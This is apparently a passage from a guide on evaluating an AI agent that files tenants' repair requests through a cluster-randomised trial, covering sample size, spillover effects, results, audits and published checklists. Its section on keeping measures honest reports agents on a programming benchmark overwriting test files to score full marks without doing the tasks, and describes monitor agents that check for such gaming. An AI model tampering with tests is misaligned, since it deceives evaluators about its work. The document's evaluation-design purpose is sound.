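Households in one district share a crew, so their results are not independent. The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, measures how alike results are within a district. It is 0 if two households in the same district are no more alike than two from different districts, and 1 if all households in a district have the same result. Even an ICC of 0.02 means here that the districts' true rates vary with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, which is more than the effect the city hopes to find.

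*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction. The evaluators multiply the sample by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of households per district. With 100 households per district and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so each group needs about 4,650 households, or 47 districts.

The result is sensitive to both numbers:

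| Households interviewed per district | ICC | Districts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 93 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 62 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 39 |

Doubling the interviews in each district saves only eight districts per group. With an ICC of 0.02, even unlimited interviews couldn't reduce the requirement below 32 districts. The same guide gives a typical ICC of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, a range wide enough to determine whether this trial is feasible. The city should calculate its own ICC from past repair records before it commits any money.

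An evaluator who forgot about clustering would choose 16 districts per group, giving the trial about a 38% chance of detecting a five-point gain instead of 80%. Analysing the households as if they were independent would be worse, because an agent with no effect would appear to have a significant one about 26% of the time. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that clustering can matter even when the ICC is low, particularly if clusters are large.

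Past records can also save money by reducing the number of districts needed. If last year's repair rates explained half of the variation between districts, adjusting for them would cut the number from 47 per group to about 32. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* lists published corrections for baseline measurements, clusters of different sizes and people who drop out.

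Adding the middle group makes the average effect harder to detect. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) shows that a trial's power to detect the average effect falls as its ability to identify spillovers rises. The city would have about a 94% chance of detecting a five-point gain with two groups of 75 districts, and about an 83% chance with three groups of 50. The middle group still seems worth including here, since overtaking is the main worry.

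Tenants in the districts without agents can still ask an ordinary chatbot to write their requests. If a fifth of them do, and it works as well as the agents, a true gain of five points will look like four, and each group will need 73 districts. The city doesn't have that many, so the interviewers ask every household whether it used AI, to at least estimate how much the comparison was diluted.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Meeting it would require 79 districts per group, which would make this trial infeasible. The paper allows a looser threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. This trial has 5,000 households per group, statistically equivalent to about 1,680 independent ones, so the usual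 threshold of 0.05 is defensible.

### What the trial finds

The agent files a complete request for 97% of reported faults, avoids duplicates for 99% and grades urgency correctly for 98%. It follows all three instructions for 95% of faults.

| | Nobody has the agent | Half of tenants have it | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed within 14 days, all households** | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.6% |
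| **Users** | – | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| **Non-users** | 50.2% | 43.7% | – |
| **Average wait of non-users** | 19 days | 23 days | – |
| **Office staff hours per week** | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| **Wasted visits** | 20% | 20% | 19% |

When every tenant has the agent, the share who get a repair on time is 0.4 percentage points higher than in districts without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to 3.8. If the company looked only at the districts where half the tenants had the agent, it could truthfully report that users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to get a repair on time. The non-users also wait two days longer than the first guardrail allows.

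The case falls in the grid's cell for high compliance and no benefit, where evaluators should suspect the brief first, but they should rule out a bad measurement before rewriting it. The interviews detected both the users' gain of 6.9 points and the non-users' loss of 6.5, so they would probably have detected a gain for the whole district too.

Requests became more complete, but wasted visits hardly fell, so the evaluators use the theory of change to decide what to check next. They read the job sheets, talk to the crews, and find that the agent records when tenants say they will be home, but the office's scheduling software ignores those times.

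They also find out why tenants with the agent got ahead. The office schedules complete requests immediately but sets incomplete ones aside until someone can phone the tenant. Requests from tenants with the agent went first where half the tenants had it, but where everyone had it, nearly all the requests were complete and nobody had an advantage.

A better model wouldn't fix this problem, which came from the brief and the office's own procedures. The brief set a complete request as the goal, but a complete request was useful only if it saved a visit. Before the trial, the city had decided to drop the current version if the results ruled out a five-point gain. The top of the interval is 3.8, so the results meet that condition.

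A compromise that lets tenants sign up if they want to would probably be the city's worst choice. It would recreate the conditions in the districts where half the tenants had the agent, except that the tenants without it would no longer be a random half, and many of them would be people without a smartphone.

It would make more sense to change the system and test again. The scheduler could use the tenants' times, the agent could confirm each visit the day before, and the office could order jobs by urgency and date instead of by how complete the form is. The first trial shows that one visit in five still fails, but not that these changes would work.

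Even if the average didn't change, the original agent might have helped tenants who struggle with forms, which would be a reasonable ground for defending it. The trial is too small to show this unless the agent's effect on those tenants differs greatly from its effect on others. Kelly and colleagues note that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

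### Keeping the measures honest

The city publishes its main outcome, guardrail limits and decision rule in a public registry before the lottery. Otherwise, the company could look at the results and propose a different measure of success, such as the share of requests that are complete when the office receives them. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing a single main outcome in advance and, if researchers have to change it, reporting both the original analysis and the new one.

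Developers need to know the rules, but they shouldn't see the conversations that will produce the final score. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar separation for agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. The agent cannot access the final test data, a second agent calculates the score, and a third inspects the record for signs of gaming. The researchers checked the third agent's verdicts against human judgement.

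The agent also mustn't be able to alter the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that agents taking SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, could overwrite its test files and score 100% without completing any of the tasks, even though the files were in a password-protected archive. The repair agent should therefore have permission to file requests but not to close them.

The evaluators have to know which agent they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. If that happens halfway through the trial, the comparison between districts remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two agents. The company should keep the same version for the whole trial if it can, and log the version in use if it can't.

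Auditors then read a random sample of traces, including ones that no program has flagged. Without this sample, they could not estimate how many cases the programs miss. Suppose the agent files 20,000 requests and a program flags 300 for exaggerated urgency. Auditors check all 300 and confirm 240, or 1.2% of all requests. They also read 400 of the 19,700 unflagged requests and find four more cases, or 1%. The program therefore probably missed about 197 cases in total, and the true rate is nearer 2.2%. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the number missed could be anywhere from about 50 to 500.

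Finally, the city should measure the outcome again after a year, because tenants may start to report more faults and the office may change how it handles requests. If the revised agent does well and the city extends it, ten randomly chosen districts could go without it for comparison. Ten might be enough to reveal a large change but not a small one. The UK guidance recommends repeating a full evaluation at intervals if the system or its setting keeps changing.

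### How the design compares with published checklists

The checklists published in 2025 and 2026 cover different parts of this design. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for tests that an agent takes before anyone relies on it. Evaluators use it to check whether only an agent with the right ability can pass a task, whether the scoring recognises success, and whether the report describes the benchmark's faults. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, flaws in the scoring of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

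The checklist would add some useful tests for the repair agent. One is to check parts of the database the agent had no reason to touch, in case it changed another tenant's request. Another is to watch for changes in the surroundings. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, stopped working properly because real websites had changed. Similarly, if the city redesigned its form during the trial, the completeness program might start to mark good requests as incomplete.

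The checklist wouldn't have revealed the overtaking, because it defines "outcome validity" as whether a passing score means that the agent completed its task, and the repair agent did complete its task.

Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines cover field trials that compare people who have access to AI with people who don't. The repair trial follows most of the important ones, including a sample-size calculation, random assignment, a check on who used AI, and planned reporting of harms. Tenants will know whether they have the agent, but the interviewers needn't, and under the guidelines researchers should report who knew which tenants had it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

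The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) is the closest match because it combines the two kinds of evaluation. It evaluates a system at four levels: whether it performs as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve. The repair agent would do well on the first two levels and fail the fourth.

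These documents are less helpful on spillovers, though, than they could be. The playbook mentions them as a risk that the tool will spread to the comparison group, and Kelly and colleagues discuss them mainly as a threat to a fair estimate. The effect on neighbours is the most important finding in the repair trial. A checklist for agents that compete for something scarce should include a separate result for people who don't have an agent.

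### What a small team can do for a tenth of the cost

The 15,000 interviews would cost $450,000 at $30 each, and testing, audits and analysis might bring the total to $500,000. Suppose a smaller city has 20 districts and a budget of $50,000.

Nearly all the work on compliance is affordable. Kapoor and colleagues' runs cost a little under $2 each on average, so 3,000 simulated conversations at a similar price would cost less than $6,000. Reading 400 traces at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. The playbook's minimum for testing a system is only 30 to 50 example conversations with expert review. That is enough to find common faults, but by the rule of three, 50 conversations without a breach are still consistent with a breach rate of up to about 6%.

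To measure the outcome, the team can give the agent to everyone in ten randomly chosen districts and use the office's records instead of interviews. With 300 requests per district and an ICC of 0.02, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten points, but little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a gain of five. If it finds no significant difference, it can't claim that the agent has no effect.

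The records also leave out tenants who never file requests, and easy new requests can inflate the rate, as the dripping taps did. The team could check for both problems by spending $15,000 on 500 interviews, but those interviews couldn't measure a small effect.

The most useful figures may be ones the office already has: how many repairs each crew completes and how many visits are wasted. If tenants who use the agent get faster repairs but the crews aren't completing more jobs, those tenants are probably being served ahead of others. The team could spot this within weeks, but it would need districts where only half the tenants have the agent to measure how much longer the others wait.

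A team this size can report that the agent follows its instructions in most cases and that serious breaches in its tests are rarer than a stated limit. It can also report whether repair times changed by a very large amount. It can't promise the city a five-point gain or tell tenants without the agent that they have lost nothing.
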